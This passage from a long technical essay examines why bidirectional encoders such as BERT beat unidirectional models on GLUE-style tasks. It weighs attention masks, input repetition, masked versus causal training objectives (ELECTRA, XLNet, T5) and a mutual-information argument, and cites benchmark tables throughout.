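The reply is that the last token must use those intermediate vectors. At each layer, "steep" attends to a vector for "bank" that the network computed without "steep", so the reinterpretation must happen at the position of "steep" or later. In a bidirectional encoder, the vector for "bank" can shift towards the riverside sense in one layer, and every other token can use the revised vector in the next. One ambiguous word is unlikely to overload the final positions, but a late sentence that changes the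 sense of a whole paragraph might. If this reply is right, the mask makes interpretation less efficient but not impossible, and more layers, wider vectors or more training could compensate for it.

In *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) propose the same reply as one of two hypotheses. The other is that last-token vectors are poor before fine-tuning, which gives fine-tuning a worse starting point. They tested neither hypothesis.

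Averaging all the token vectors does not remove the difficulty. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Token Prepending*, derive limits on how much a unidirectional model's vector for a text of $n$ tokens can change when input token $i$ changes slightly:

$$\text{last token: } K A_{n,i} \qquad\qquad \text{mean: } \frac{K}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} A_{j,i}$$

Here $K$ is a constant that depends on the number of layers, and $A_{j,i}$ is the share of token $i$ in what reaches token $j$ across all layers. Each row of $A$ sums to 1, and $A_{j,i} = 0$ when $i$ comes after $j$. Ding and colleagues favour the mean, because the last-token limit depends on a single entry that may be tiny. But the mean also has a bias. If every token draws equally on all the tokens it can attend to, the limits for "The bank was steep", in units of $K$, are:

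| Pooling | The | bank | was | steep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mean | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The mean gives the least influence to "steep", the only word that distinguishes this sentence from "The bank was closed". With a bidirectional mask and the same even shares, the limit would be 0.25 for all four words under either method. Real attention is not even, and these are upper limits, so the example only illustrates the direction of the bias.

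### Which tasks should suffer most

Devlin and colleagues expected the left-to-right restriction to be "sub-optimal" for sentence-level tasks and potentially "very harmful" for tasks that need a prediction at each token. In SQuAD, for example, BERT scores every passage token as a possible start of the answer by taking the dot product of its vector and a learned start vector. In a left-to-right model, the last token's vector can draw on the whole passage, but each earlier token would still be scored with a vector that lacks the words after it. If the question is "When did the ship sink?" and the passage reads "It left port in 1911, and 1912 was the year it sank", the model has to score "1912" with a vector that cannot depend on "sank".

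The ablation in the BERT paper fits this prediction, since the left-to-right model's score dropped far more on SQuAD than on most of the GLUE tasks.

If this explanation is right, a unidirectional model should trail BERT by more on GLUE's sentence-pair tasks than on its single-sentence tasks, since it processes the whole first sentence without the second. The results of the rerun by Nityasya and colleagues are ambiguous. With the doubtful MNLI score corrected to 82.4, BERT's average lead is 2.6 points on the six pair tasks and 5.3 on the two single-sentence tasks, the opposite of the expected pattern. But the single-sentence lead comes mostly from CoLA, where fine-tuning is erratic, and the pair average includes the reversal on RTE. Without those two tasks, BERT leads by 3.5 points on the pair tasks and 1.3 on SST-2, the one remaining single-sentence task.

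### Testing what the vectors contain

A more direct test is to look for the missing information in the vectors. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared BERT with two of Meta's unidirectional Llama models. They kept the models' weights fixed and trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict properties of a word from the final-layer vectors.

One dataset consists of five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge", with the subject in second position and the object in fifth. The probe has to predict whether the subject or the object is animate, using the vector at just one position. These are its accuracies in per cent, where guessing gives about 50:

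| Model and target | 1st word | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, subject | 94.2 | 100 | 96.6 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion weights), subject | 54.7 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 96.2 |
| BERT-base, object | 94.2 | 87.0 | 91.4 | 94.8 | 98.2 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion weights), object | 54.4 | 49.6 | 49.7 | 51.0 | 100 |

Llama's vectors before the target word contain essentially nothing about it, although the model is more than 60 times the size of BERT-base. Greater scale could not change this, because the mask prevents earlier positions from using later words. But the results at later positions support the last-token objection. From the third word on, Llama's vectors predict the subject's animacy better than BERT's do. When Feng and colleagues used Llama models with a bidirectional mask and some further training, results improved at the early positions but became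 worse at the later ones.

Animacy is mostly a fixed property of a word. Four other tests are closer to the "bank" example, because context can change the answer:

- **Telicity:** does the verb describe an event with a natural end, as in "build a house" but not "swim in a lake"?
- **Duration:** does the verb describe something lasting or something instantaneous?
- **Ratings:** how concrete is the word in its sentence, and how strongly does it relate to senses such as vision and hearing, according to human judges?
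- **Same sense:** does a word have the same meaning in two sentences?

In each case the probe gets only the vector for the word itself, or the cosine similarity of two such vectors in the same-sense test. (Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors agree, with 1 for the same direction.)

| Test | BERT-base | BERT-large | Llama, 1.3 billion | Llama 2, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
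| Telicity, accuracy | 82.9 | 82.4 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| Duration, accuracy | 91.7 | 90.6 | 90.7 | 90.9 |
| Concreteness, share of variance predicted | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Sensory ratings, share of variance predicted | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Same sense, accuracy | 61.8 | 67.9 | 57.5 | 53.6 |

The explanation from two-sided context predicts the same-sense result. The test set has only 280 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about three points, but the 14-point difference between BERT-large and Llama 2 is too large to dismiss as noise.

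The telicity result is harder to reconcile with this explanation. The words that determine telicity often come after the verb, as in "eat an apple" and "eat apples". Llama's vector for "eat" cannot depend on those words, yet Llama is as accurate as BERT. Feng and colleagues got lower scores when they supplied the word without its sentence, so context matters, but the words before the verb may provide most of the information the probe uses.

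Feng and colleagues compare their rating results with an earlier study by Qorib, Moon and Ng (2024), which found that decoder-only models represented word meaning worse than encoders did. The answer evidently depends on the test. Neither result isolates the effect of the attention mask, because BERT and Llama also differ in size, data and training objective. Llama's final layer learns to predict the next word, so its vector for "bank" may represent "bank" poorly for reasons unrelated to the missing right-hand context.

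### Feeding the text twice

If the missing context is the problem, supplying it should help. Springer and colleagues supplied it without changing the model by putting the text into the prompt twice, with an instruction such as "rewrite the sentence", and pooling only the vectors of the second copy. In "The bank was steep. The bank was steep.", the second "bank" comes after the first "steep", so it can attend to that word even with a unidirectional mask.

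They first checked that the vectors pick up this information, using Mistral-7B, a unidirectional model with seven billion weights. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 write sets of three sentences with the same beginning. The second sentence's ending paraphrased the first's, and the third's had a different meaning. When the model is given one copy of each sentence, the vectors for the shared beginning are the same in all three, because they depend only on the words up to that point. With two copies of each sentence, the vectors for the beginning were typically more similar when the endings agreed in meaning.

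They then used the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), which tests how well a single vector per text works for tasks such as search, clustering and judging similarity. These are average scores for Mistral-7B. The fine-tuned versions learned from about 1.5 million examples to give related texts similar vectors.

| Setting | Pooling | One copy | Two copies | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning, 26 datasets | mean | 45.88 | 55.07 | 9.19 |
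| No fine-tuning, 26 datasets | last token | 32.52 | 36.60 | 4.08 |
| Fine-tuned, 56 datasets | mean | 62.96 | 64.22 | 1.26 |
| Fine-tuned, 56 datasets | last token | 63.98 | 64.68 | 0.70 |

Without fine-tuning, repetition produces large gains, the largest on sentence similarity, where the score rises from 56.97 to 72.40. As expected, on most of the similarity datasets, single-copy vectors overrate pairs with similar first halves more than pairs with similar second halves, and repetition removes the difference. But the gain is less uniform than Springer and colleagues describe. With repetition, LLaMA-2-7B improved on average but scored lower on retrieval and pair classification.

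Another of their results weakens the case that repetition is essential. When Mistral-7B was given only one copy of the text and asked to summarise it in one word, the last token's vector scored 54.96, almost the same as with repetition. This method was much more sensitive to the wording of the prompt, but the last token's vector can evidently capture the needed information from a single copy when the prompt asks for a summary.

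Fine-tuned models are the closer comparison with GLUE, and for them the benefit of repeating the text falls to 0.7 points with last-token pooling. Repetition doubles the compute for each training example, but that does not explain the remaining benefit, because the two-copy model was already ahead of the fully trained one-copy model after 280 of its 720 training steps. Springer and colleagues say they cannot fully explain why repetition still helps once fine-tuning has taught the last token to represent the text. Removing the causal mask before fine-tuning gave a score of 64.23, between those of the one-copy and two-copy models.

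Repetition gives the model right-hand context, but it also doubles the number of positions at which the network computes. Ding and colleagues separated the two effects by keeping both copies in the input but preventing the second from attending to the first. The average on four similarity tasks fell from 68.00 to 54.25, so the benefit depends on access to the first copy, not just on a longer input. Repetition did not consistently improve retrieval, however. Mistral-7B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2-1.5B all scored higher with it on five datasets and lower on the other two, ArguAna and SciFact. Mistral-7B's SciFact score fell from 42.10 to 28.93.

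Repeating the input also helps when models generate answers. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested repeating the whole prompt on seven commercial and open models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the models did not reason step by step, repetition gave significantly better results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark and significantly worse results in none. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length gave no improvement.

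The pattern of gains resembles the premise-hypothesis example. On multiple-choice tests, repeating the prompt helped more when the answer options came before the question, an order in which a model given only one copy must process the options without the question. In an extreme case, the prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th. Repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on this task from 21.33% to 97.33%.

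When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, repetition gave almost no benefit, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. They note that such reasoning often begins by restating the question, which already provides a second copy. *PARTREP* (2026) repeats only the tokens it scores as most informative, and matches or exceeds full repetition on eight benchmarks.

The explanation predicts the greatest benefit for tasks that label individual tokens. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (Kukić, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning seven unidirectional models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights on four such tasks, including finding names and marking words that refer to events. Repeating the input once clearly improved results across models and tasks. Mistral-7B with four repetitions averaged 83.79, compared with 78.53 for RoBERTa,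 a 2019 encoder in the BERT family with 0.35 billion weights.

The largest improvement came from the first repetition, which already gives every token in the final copy access to the whole text. However, two, four or eight repetitions gave the best result for 24 of the 28 combinations of model and task, which suggests that right-hand context is not all that matters. That count groups three settings together, which gives them more chances to include the best result. Kukić and colleagues attribute the improvement from further repetitions to additional processing capacity for each token.

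They also compared models of similar size by using only the first layers of a small Qwen3 model, which left 0.34 billion weights. This reduced model needed at least two copies of each text to perform about as well as RoBERTa, and Qwen3 is a 2025 model, six years newer than RoBERTa, so the result does not show how unidirectional and bidirectional models would compare with equal data and computation.

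## The explanation from the training objective

BERT and GPT differ in their pretraining objectives as well as their attention masks. According to this explanation, predicting hidden tokens teaches a model features that suit classification better than those learned from next-token prediction, regardless of the attention mask. If so, two models with the same attention mask but different objectives should score differently on GLUE.

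### Connections between contexts and targets

*Look Ahead or Look Around?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024) expresses this idea mathematically. It treats pretraining as a collection of pairs, each made up of a target token and its context, which is the earlier text in CLM and the visible tokens in MLM. Linking each context to every target that occurs with it produces a graph, in which two contexts are connected if they share a target or are joined by a longer chain of links.

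Take four film reviews of three words each. "Lovely tender film", "charming tender story" and "lovely gentle story" are favourable, and "dull clumsy plot" is not. CLM makes these connections (the first word of each review has no context, so the table leaves it out as a target):

| Context | Targets | Group |
|---|---|---|
| lovely | tender, gentle | 1 |
| charming | tender | 1 |
| lovely tender | film | 2 |
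| charming tender | story | 3 |
| lovely gentle | story | 3 |
| dull | clumsy | 4 |
| dull clumsy | plot | 5 |

No line joins one group to another, so "lovely tender" and "lovely gentle" are unconnected even though both come from favourable reviews.

Now suppose that MLM hides two of the three words:

| Context | Targets | Group |
|---|---|---|
| lovely ___ ___ | tender, gentle, film, story | 1 |
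| charming ___ ___ | tender, story | 1 |
| ___ tender ___ | lovely, charming, film, story | 1 |
| ___ gentle ___ | lovely, story | 1 |
| ___ ___ film | lovely, tender | 1 |
| ___ ___ story | lovely, charming, tender, gentle | 1 |
| dull ___ ___ | clumsy, plot | 2 |
| ___ clumsy ___ | dull, plot | 2 |
| ___ ___ plot | dull, clumsy | 2 |

Each context now has targets in two positions, and the extra lines join all the favourable reviews into one group, so the groups match the labels exactly.

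### From connections to classification errors

To relate the graph to classification, Zhang and colleagues write it as a matrix with one row per context $X$ and one column per target $X^+$. Each entry is the probability of the pair, scaled by how common its two members are:

$$\bar{A}_{X,X^+} = \frac{P(X, X^+)}{\sqrt{P(X)\,P(X^+)}}$$

They also replace the usual logarithmic loss with a simpler one, which rewards a high score for the correct target and penalises the squared scores of unrelated tokens. They prove that minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising $\lVert \bar{A} - FW^\top \rVert^2$. The rows of $F$ are the network's vectors for the contexts and the rows of $W$ are its vectors for the targets, both rescaled by frequency.

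Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, and its singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$ measure how strong those patterns are. A network whose vectors contain $t$ numbers can reproduce only $t$ patterns, so at best it keeps the $t$ strongest. Zhang and colleagues then fix the network's weights, train a linear classifier on its vectors, and derive an upper limit on the classifier's error rate:

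$$\text{error} \;\leq\; c_1 \sum_{j>t} \sigma_j^4 \;+\; c_2\,\alpha$$

The sum measures the patterns that did not fit. The labelling error $\alpha$ is the probability that a context and its target have different labels, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants.

No singular value of $\bar{A}$ exceeds 1, and the number that equal 1 is the number of separate groups in the graph. A graph with many groups therefore has many strong patterns competing for limited room. In the four reviews, $\alpha$ is zero because no word appears under both labels, so the sum decides the comparison. With vectors of two numbers, it works out as follows:

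| Objective | Separate groups | Sum in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| CLM | 5 | 3.06 |
| MLM, two words hidden | 2 | 0.32 |
| MLM, one word hidden | 9 | 7.00 |

When MLM hides two words, the two strongest patterns are the two groups of contexts. All favourable contexts get one vector and all unfavourable contexts get another. Under CLM, five patterns tie for strongest, and the loss does not favour a pair that separates the labels.

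Hiding only one word makes MLM worse than CLM here, because each context then has a single target. The general result requires more than one hidden token for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues prove it for an artificial language with $r$ classes of text, each $s$ tokens long, in which every class has its own set of words for every position. CLM gives $rs$ singular values equal to 1. With $h$ tokens hidden, MLM gives only $r$ of them, and the other $r(s-1)$ shrink to

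$$\sqrt{\frac{s-h}{h\,(s-1)}}$$

For texts of 512 tokens with 77 of them hidden, this is about 0.11. With two classes and 768-dimensional vectors, the sum in the error limit is then 256 for CLM and about 0.03 for MLM.

### How far the assumptions hold

The artificial language favours MLM because its words never change position, whereas in English "story" can be the second word of one review and the third of another. Adding two shorter reviews to the example, "lovely film" and "lovely story", connects "lovely" to both "film" and "story", which merges all the favourable contexts under CLM too. Common words such as "the" would join far more contexts, including some with opposite labels.

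The result also depends on text length. With two classes and 128 tokens, the artificial language has only 256 singular values above zero. They all fit into a vector of 768 numbers, so the sum is zero for both objectives and the predicted advantage disappears. Most of BERT's pretraining steps used 128-token sequences.

Zhang and colleagues assume that the labelling error is negligible, which is hard to reconcile with most of GLUE. In MNLI, each label belongs to a pair of sentences. "The man is outdoors" can follow from one premise and contradict another, so neither the hypothesis nor any word in it has a label by itself. Fine-tuning for GLUE also usually adjusts all of a model's weights, while their limit on the error applies to fixed vectors. And since it is an upper limit, a lower value for MLM does not guarantee a lower error.

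To get evidence from real text, Zhang and colleagues pretrained GPT-style and BERT-style models on part of the Pile, a large mixed collection of English text, and compared 8,000 vectors from each. Among the 100,000 most similar pairs, BERT's vectors were considerably more alike. The researchers used this similarity as a stand-in for the connections in the matrix, which is too large to compute. But the two models also had different attention masks, which could have changed the similarities.

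### An autoregressive objective with more varied targets

If the trouble with CLM is that each context has only one target position, varying the position should help. Zhang and colleagues tested a version in which each stretch of text predicts either of the next two tokens. After "my dog", for example, the target can be "is" or "hairy". They pretrained 16-layer decoder-only models on the Pile and fine-tuned them on GLUE, with these test scores:

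| Task | Standard CLM | Varied targets | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 54.3 | 56.4 | +2.1 |
| MRPC | 81.9 | 85.1 | +3.2 |
| STS-B | 82.1 | 83.7 | +1.6 |
| CoLA | 30.9 | 34.2 | +3.3 |
| SST-2 | 90.3 | 89.9 | −0.4 |
| QNLI | 84.7 | 87.2 | +2.5 |
| QQP | 85.6 | 86.3 | +0.7 |
| MNLI, matched | 78.2 | 80.5 | +2.3 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 79.3 | 80.6 | +1.3 |
| Average | 74.1 | 76.0 | +1.9 |

The gains on MNLI and QNLI, two of the larger tasks, are the most persuasive. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, although the SST-2 score fell slightly. They did not train an MLM model in the same setting for GLUE, so the experiment cannot show how much the new targets narrow the gap to BERT.

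Some of the 1.9 points may also come from the attention mask. To predict two tokens at once, the model processes the text in pairs of tokens that can attend to each other. The first token of each pair can therefore use the token to its right, which standard CLM forbids.

Zhang and colleagues ran the same comparison on images, where it is possible to see what fine-tuning does to the advantage. These are accuracies on ImageNet for their larger network, which predicts patches of an image instead of words:

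| Target drawn from | Fixed weights, linear classifier | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| next patch only | 56.2 | 82.5 |
| next 2 | 59.4 | 82.9 |
| next 3 | 59.6 | 82.7 |
| next 4 | 58.8 | 82.5 |

Varied targets add about three points when the weights are fixed, which is the case the theory covers. Fine-tuning reduces the gain to 0.4 points at most, and drawing from the next four patches gives no gain. However, a smaller network kept a gain of 2.1 points after fine-tuning.

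A recent result from outside language goes against the theory, even with the models' weights fixed. *Hypnos* (2026) compares next-token prediction with a bidirectional masked model, which has half of the time steps hidden, on recordings of sleep physiology. Linear classifiers performed very similarly on the two models' vectors.

### Targets per text

MLM's obvious disadvantage is that it learns from fewer predictions. In a 512-token text, hiding 15% of the tokens gives about 77 targets. CLM gives 511, one for every token after the first, for a similar amount of computation. BERT predicted only about 6.5 billion of the roughly 43 billion tokens in its pretraining, while GPT predicted nearly all of its 33 billion.

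Some predictions teach a model more than others. By filling the blank in "my ___ is hairy", a model can learn how an animal relates to a description that comes later, whereas predicting the next word from "my" alone teaches it mainly which nouns are common. If all predictions were equally useful, GPT should have learned more than BERT, because GPT predicts every token and BERT predicts only a fraction of them. Devlin and colleagues acknowledged this drawback and found that MLM converged slightly more slowly, but they considered the improvement in accuracy well worth the extra training.

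Hiding more tokens gives the model more targets but less text to predict them from. *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (2022) separates these two effects by hiding 20% of a text twice, choosing different tokens each time, so that the model predicts 40% of the tokens but never has more than 20% hidden at once. Results improved with a higher prediction rate and worsened with a higher corruption rate.

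### The mask token

Another possible disadvantage of MLM is the mismatch caused by its marker, which appears throughout pretraining but never in fine-tuning. Devlin and colleagues compared the mixture that BERT uses to reduce this mismatch with several others, on MNLI and on finding names in text:

| What replaces the selected tokens | Names, fixed vectors | Names, fine-tuned | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
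| BERT's mixture | 94.9 | 95.4 | 84.2 |
| markers only | 94.0 | 94.9 | 84.3 |
| markers for 80%, the rest unchanged | 94.7 | 95.2 | 84.4 |
| random words only | 94.6 | 94.9 | 83.6 |

Using only markers lowered the score by 0.9 points when the vectors stayed fixed, but it made no real difference on MNLI, where fine-tuning could adapt the network to ordinary input. The 2022 masking paper found no clear benefit from BERT's mixture when 40% of the tokens were hidden, and four of its five scores were slightly lower with the mixture than with markers alone. So the mismatch seems to be a minor problem for fine-tuned models, though the marker may also take up dimensions of the vectors that other information could use.

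### ELECTRA's intermediate objectives

*ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) tests how much each disadvantage matters by comparing a series of objectives between BERT's and its own. ELECTRA's objective uses two networks. A small generator, trained with MLM, fills the hidden positions with plausible words, and the main network classifies every token as original or replaced. If the generator turns "my dog is hairy" into "my dog is friendly", the correct labels are original, original, original, replaced. Only the main network is kept after pretraining.

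This arrangement removes the marker from the main network's input and gives it a target at every position. Clark and colleagues introduced the two changes separately, using models the size of BERT-base. The scores are GLUE development-set averages:

| Objective | Prediction | Positions with a target | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | original token, from mostly markers | 15% | 82.2 |
| Replace MLM | original token, from the generator's words | 15% | 82.4 |
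| ELECTRA 15% | original or replaced | 15% | 82.4 |
| All-Tokens MLM | original token, from the generator's words | all | 84.3 |
| ELECTRA | original or replaced | all | 85.0 |

Replacing the markers with real words added only 0.2 points. That may understate the harm done by the markers, since the generator's wrong guesses can mislead the network in a way that a marker cannot. Extending the loss from 15% of positions to all of them added much more, 1.9 points when the model restored the original tokens and 2.6 when it detected replacements.

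All five models use bidirectional attention, so the attention mask cannot explain these differences. They show that the objective matters in its own right, and that BERT outscored GPT despite its small number of targets. But they are not enough to conclude that MLM with as many targets as CLM would lead by a further two points, because most of the added targets in All-Tokens MLM are words that the model only has to recognise as correct and copy.

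The objective made a larger difference in smaller models. An ELECTRA with 14 million weights scored 79.9, compared with 75.1 for a BERT of the same size and training compute. That 4.8-point difference is as large as BERT's original lead over GPT. The small ELECTRA also outscored GPT, which had 117 million weights, took about 30 times as much compute to train and scored 78.8 on the same development sets. Clark and colleagues trained the small models to convergence, so faster learning alone doesn't explain ELECTRA's advantage there.

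The theory of connected texts does not explain this result, because it concerns models that predict which token belongs in a position, and ELECTRA's main network never does that. Clark and colleagues speculate that the network benefits from not having to model the full range of words that could fill each position.

ELECTRA's objective may still have an advantage in newer models. *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (2025) pretrains ModernBERT on the same French data as a DeBERTaV3 model. ModernBERT is the newer encoder and uses MLM, while DeBERTaV3 uses an objective like ELECTRA's. DeBERTaV3 learned from fewer examples and scored higher overall, although ModernBERT was faster. The two also differ in architecture, so the objective is only one possible reason for DeBERTaV3's better results.

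### Predicting tokens in random order

*XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) offers an alternative to both CLM and MLM. It predicts words one by one, as CLM does, but in a random order. For "my dog is hairy", the order might be "hairy", "my", "is", "dog". The model would then predict "dog" from the words on both sides of it, without any marker in the input. The words keep their original position labels, so the network still has the normal word order.

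XLNet's random prediction order also lets it use one hidden token to predict another. If BERT hides both "New" and "York" in "New York is a city", it predicts each from "is a city" alone. XLNet can predict "New" first and then use it to predict "York". Yang and colleagues argue that this gives a denser training signal. But XLNet does not predict many more tokens than BERT, because predicting tokens from very little context slowed training. It predicts only the last sixth or seventh of each random order, or about 73 to 85 tokens in a text of 512.

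Trained on BERT's data, the larger XLNet outscored the best of three BERT-large variants on all eight GLUE tasks that Yang and colleagues tested, by an average of 1.7 points. RTE accounts for over half of that, and without it the lead is 0.9 points. XLNet also used a newer architecture, Transformer-XL, so they trained smaller models to separate its effect from that of the objective:

| Model | MNLI, matched | SST-2 | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) |
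|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.3 | 92.8 | 76.3 |
| BERT's objective with Transformer-XL | 84.9 | 92.6 | 79.6 |
| XLNet, predicting a seventh | 85.8 | 92.7 | 81.3 |
| XLNet, predicting a sixth | 85.6 | 93.4 | 81.0 |

On MNLI, the architecture accounts for about half a point, and XLNet's objective adds between 0.7 and 1.0 points. Part of this small gain comes from choosing targets in runs of neighbouring tokens rather than from the random order. Without those runs, the version that predicts a sixth of the tokens scored 85.5.

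These differences soon mattered less, once RoBERTa improved on BERT's training. RoBERTa kept MLM but used far more text and computation, and averaged 88.9 on the eight GLUE development sets, compared with 84.1 for BERT-large. An XLNet trained on a similar scale, with RoBERTa's settings, averaged 89.2. At that scale, random-order prediction added only about 0.2 points over MLM (before rounding), while RoBERTa's better training had added almost five over BERT-large.

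XLNet weakens the idea that BERT's features are good because BERT hides tokens. A model that predicts tokens one at a time can do equally well if its predictions draw on both sides of the text. However, XLNet's random prediction order changes both what the model predicts and which tokens can attend to each other in pretraining.

### Changing the objective under each mask

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced Google's T5 model, has the most systematic comparison from this period. Every model reads the input and then writes its answer as text, such as "entailment". The MLM-like objective, called denoising, removes 15% of the tokens and trains the model to write out the missing pieces. The alternative is ordinary language modelling. Models that can read a prefix bidirectionally do so, then predict the rest of the text.

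| Attention over the input | Objective | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unidirectional | denoising | 74.70 | 55.02 | 61.14 |
| Unidirectional | language modelling | 73.78 | 56.51 | 53.81 |
| Bidirectional, one network | denoising | 81.82 | 68.11 | 78.94 |
| Bidirectional, one network | language modelling | 79.68 | 64.86 | 76.87 |
| Bidirectional, separate encoder and decoder | denoising | 83.28 | 71.36 | 80.88 |
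| Bidirectional, separate encoder and decoder | language modelling | 79.56 | 64.29 | 76.02 |

The unidirectional rows directly test whether the objective helps regardless of the mask. In those rows, denoising raised the GLUE score by 0.9 points and SQuAD by 7.3, but lowered SuperGLUE by 1.5. The T5 paper's own SuperGLUE scores therefore contradict its conclusion that denoising always gives better results. The benefit is clearer with bidirectional attention, where denoising raised GLUE by 2.1 points for the single network and 3.7 for the encoder and decoder. The objective seems to work better with the bidirectional mask than without it.

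Small differences in this table may be noise. Language modelling with a separate encoder and decoder scored 79.56 on GLUE in one comparison and 80.69 in another, although the combination was apparently the same. That difference is larger than the benefit of denoising under the unidirectional mask. Changing the mask of the single network made a much larger difference, 5.9 points on GLUE with language modelling and 7.1 with denoising.

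The T5 experiments also varied the details of denoising. Removing spans that averaged 2, 3, 5 or 10 tokens, instead of choosing tokens independently, changed the GLUE score by less than half a point. Deleting tokens without leaving a marker raised the score to 84.44, mostly because of a higher CoLA score, perhaps because noticing a missing word resembles judging whether a sentence is grammatical. Removing half of the tokens lowered the GLUE score to 81.27. In the artificial language of Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, hiding more tokens always makes the singular values smaller. Their analysis sets aside labelling error, which likely explains the difference, since a text's label is harder to infer when half its words are missing.

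A model trained to restore the order of shuffled words scored only 73.17, almost ten points below one trained with BERT-style denoising. Its encoder had bidirectional attention and access to every word, and the model had to output the whole text. Evidently, bidirectional attention and a large number of targets are not enough for a high score if the model learns the wrong things from its training task.

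These experiments date from 2018 to 2020 and used models that are small by current standards. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues more recently compared MLM and CLM using matched data and models with 210 million parameters, all fine-tuned with bidirectional attention. MLM still scored about two points higher on the average of SST-2, QQP and MNLI.

### Whether the objective can vary alone

The theory of Zhang and colleagues treats the position of the target as the decisive difference between MLM and CLM, but the contexts differ too. CLM contexts are always beginnings of texts, while MLM contexts are random selections of tokens. In the film-review example, hiding one word instead of two moved MLM from the best result to the worst, although the targets could still be in any position. The change altered the amount of visible text and the number of targets for each context. Their experiment with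 varied targets comes closer to isolating the effect of the target's position, because its contexts remain beginnings of texts, apart from the small change to the attention mask.

Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, describes both objectives with the same equations, so the objectives differ only in which tokens count as the context. Wang proves that if a model predicts accurately, the vectors it uses to score two reasonably common tokens will be close together when those tokens occur in similar contexts and far apart when they do not.

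For example, "a" and "an" follow much the same words, so under CLM their contexts are similar and their scoring vectors should be close. Under MLM, the context usually includes the next word, which nearly always determines which one is correct, as in "a dog" and "an apple", so their vectors should be far apart. This difference comes only from which text is visible, and the theorem does not establish which arrangement of vectors is better for classification.

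More visible text is not better for every purpose. Cai and Shi (2026), in *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction*, consider data that mix distinct kinds of text, such as code and prose. Suppose that 70% of the texts are prose but a model treats the two as equally common. With nothing visible, this error adds about 0.08 nats to its loss (a nat is the unit of loss when computed with natural logarithms). If the visible words already make it 99.9% certain that the text is prose, the error adds only about 0.0005 nats. A model that always sees most of the text can therefore reach nearly the lowest possible loss while being badly wrong about how common each kind of text is. CLM is less exposed to this problem because it also makes predictions near the start of a text, where little is visible. The weakness probably matters little for GLUE, since a classifier has to recognise what kind of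 text it has been given and can learn from the labelled examples how common each answer is.

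## The explanation from mutual information

The explanations from two-sided context and from the training objective both concern how a model gets good vectors. A third explanation compares the finished vectors by how much information they contain about the text and its label. *FlowNIB* (Kowsher, Prottasha and colleagues, 2026) argues that bidirectional encoders score higher because their layers hold more of this information than those of unidirectional models, and supports the argument with an inequality and measurements.

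### Mutual information and the information bottleneck

The entropy $H(Y)$ measures how uncertain a label $Y$ is. If favourable and unfavourable film reviews are equally common, the label has an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose that anyone who knows the representation $Z$ of a review can always be 90% sure of the label. The remaining uncertainty, $H(Y \mid Z)$, is then 0.47 bits, and the mutual information is the difference:

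$$I(Z;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid Z) = 1 - 0.47 = 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

The same definition gives the information that $Z$ holds about the text $X$, which is $I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z)$.

In 2000 Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed the information bottleneck, a way to define a good representation with these two quantities. The best $Z$ is the one that minimises

$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y)$$

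where $\beta$ sets the value of information about the label. A good vector for a film review would keep the reviewer's verdict and drop the names of the actors.

In this framework, information about the text counts against a layer. Kowsher and colleagues adapt the framework to rate a layer highly when it holds a lot of information about both the text and the label. Only the information about the label can directly explain a higher GLUE score, since information about the actors' names does not help to classify the review.

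### The inequality and its proof

Let $Z^{\rightarrow}$ be the vectors of a model that reads left to right and $Z^{\leftarrow}$ those of a model that reads right to left. Kowsher and colleagues define the bidirectional representation as the two sets together, $Z^{\leftrightarrow} = (Z^{\rightarrow}, Z^{\leftarrow})$. The proof takes one line:

$$I(X;Z^{\leftrightarrow}) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z^{\rightarrow}, Z^{\leftarrow}) \;\geq\; H(X) - H(X \mid Z^{\rightarrow}) = I(X;Z^{\rightarrow})$$

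The middle step holds because additional information cannot, on average, increase uncertainty. Replacing $X$ with $Y$ gives the same result for the label. The two sides are equal if the backward vectors contain no information about the text beyond what the forward vectors contain.

The claim has become more cautious since the paper's first version, *How Bidirectionality Helps Language Models Learn Better via Dynamic Bottleneck Estimation* (2025). The abstract of that version reported a proof that bidirectional representations are "strictly more informative under mild conditions". The abstract of the retitled version, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, presents only a hypothesis that bidirectional layers retain more useful signal "at comparable capacity". In their conference slides, Kowsher and colleagues still present the inequality as a theorem and conclude that bidirectional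 layers carry strictly more information, but the proof establishes only that they carry at least as much.

### Why the inequality does not apply to BERT

The proof works equally well whether $Z^{\leftarrow}$ comes from a model that reads backwards, a second left-to-right model, or a source unrelated to the text, because adding any variable to a representation cannot reduce its information.

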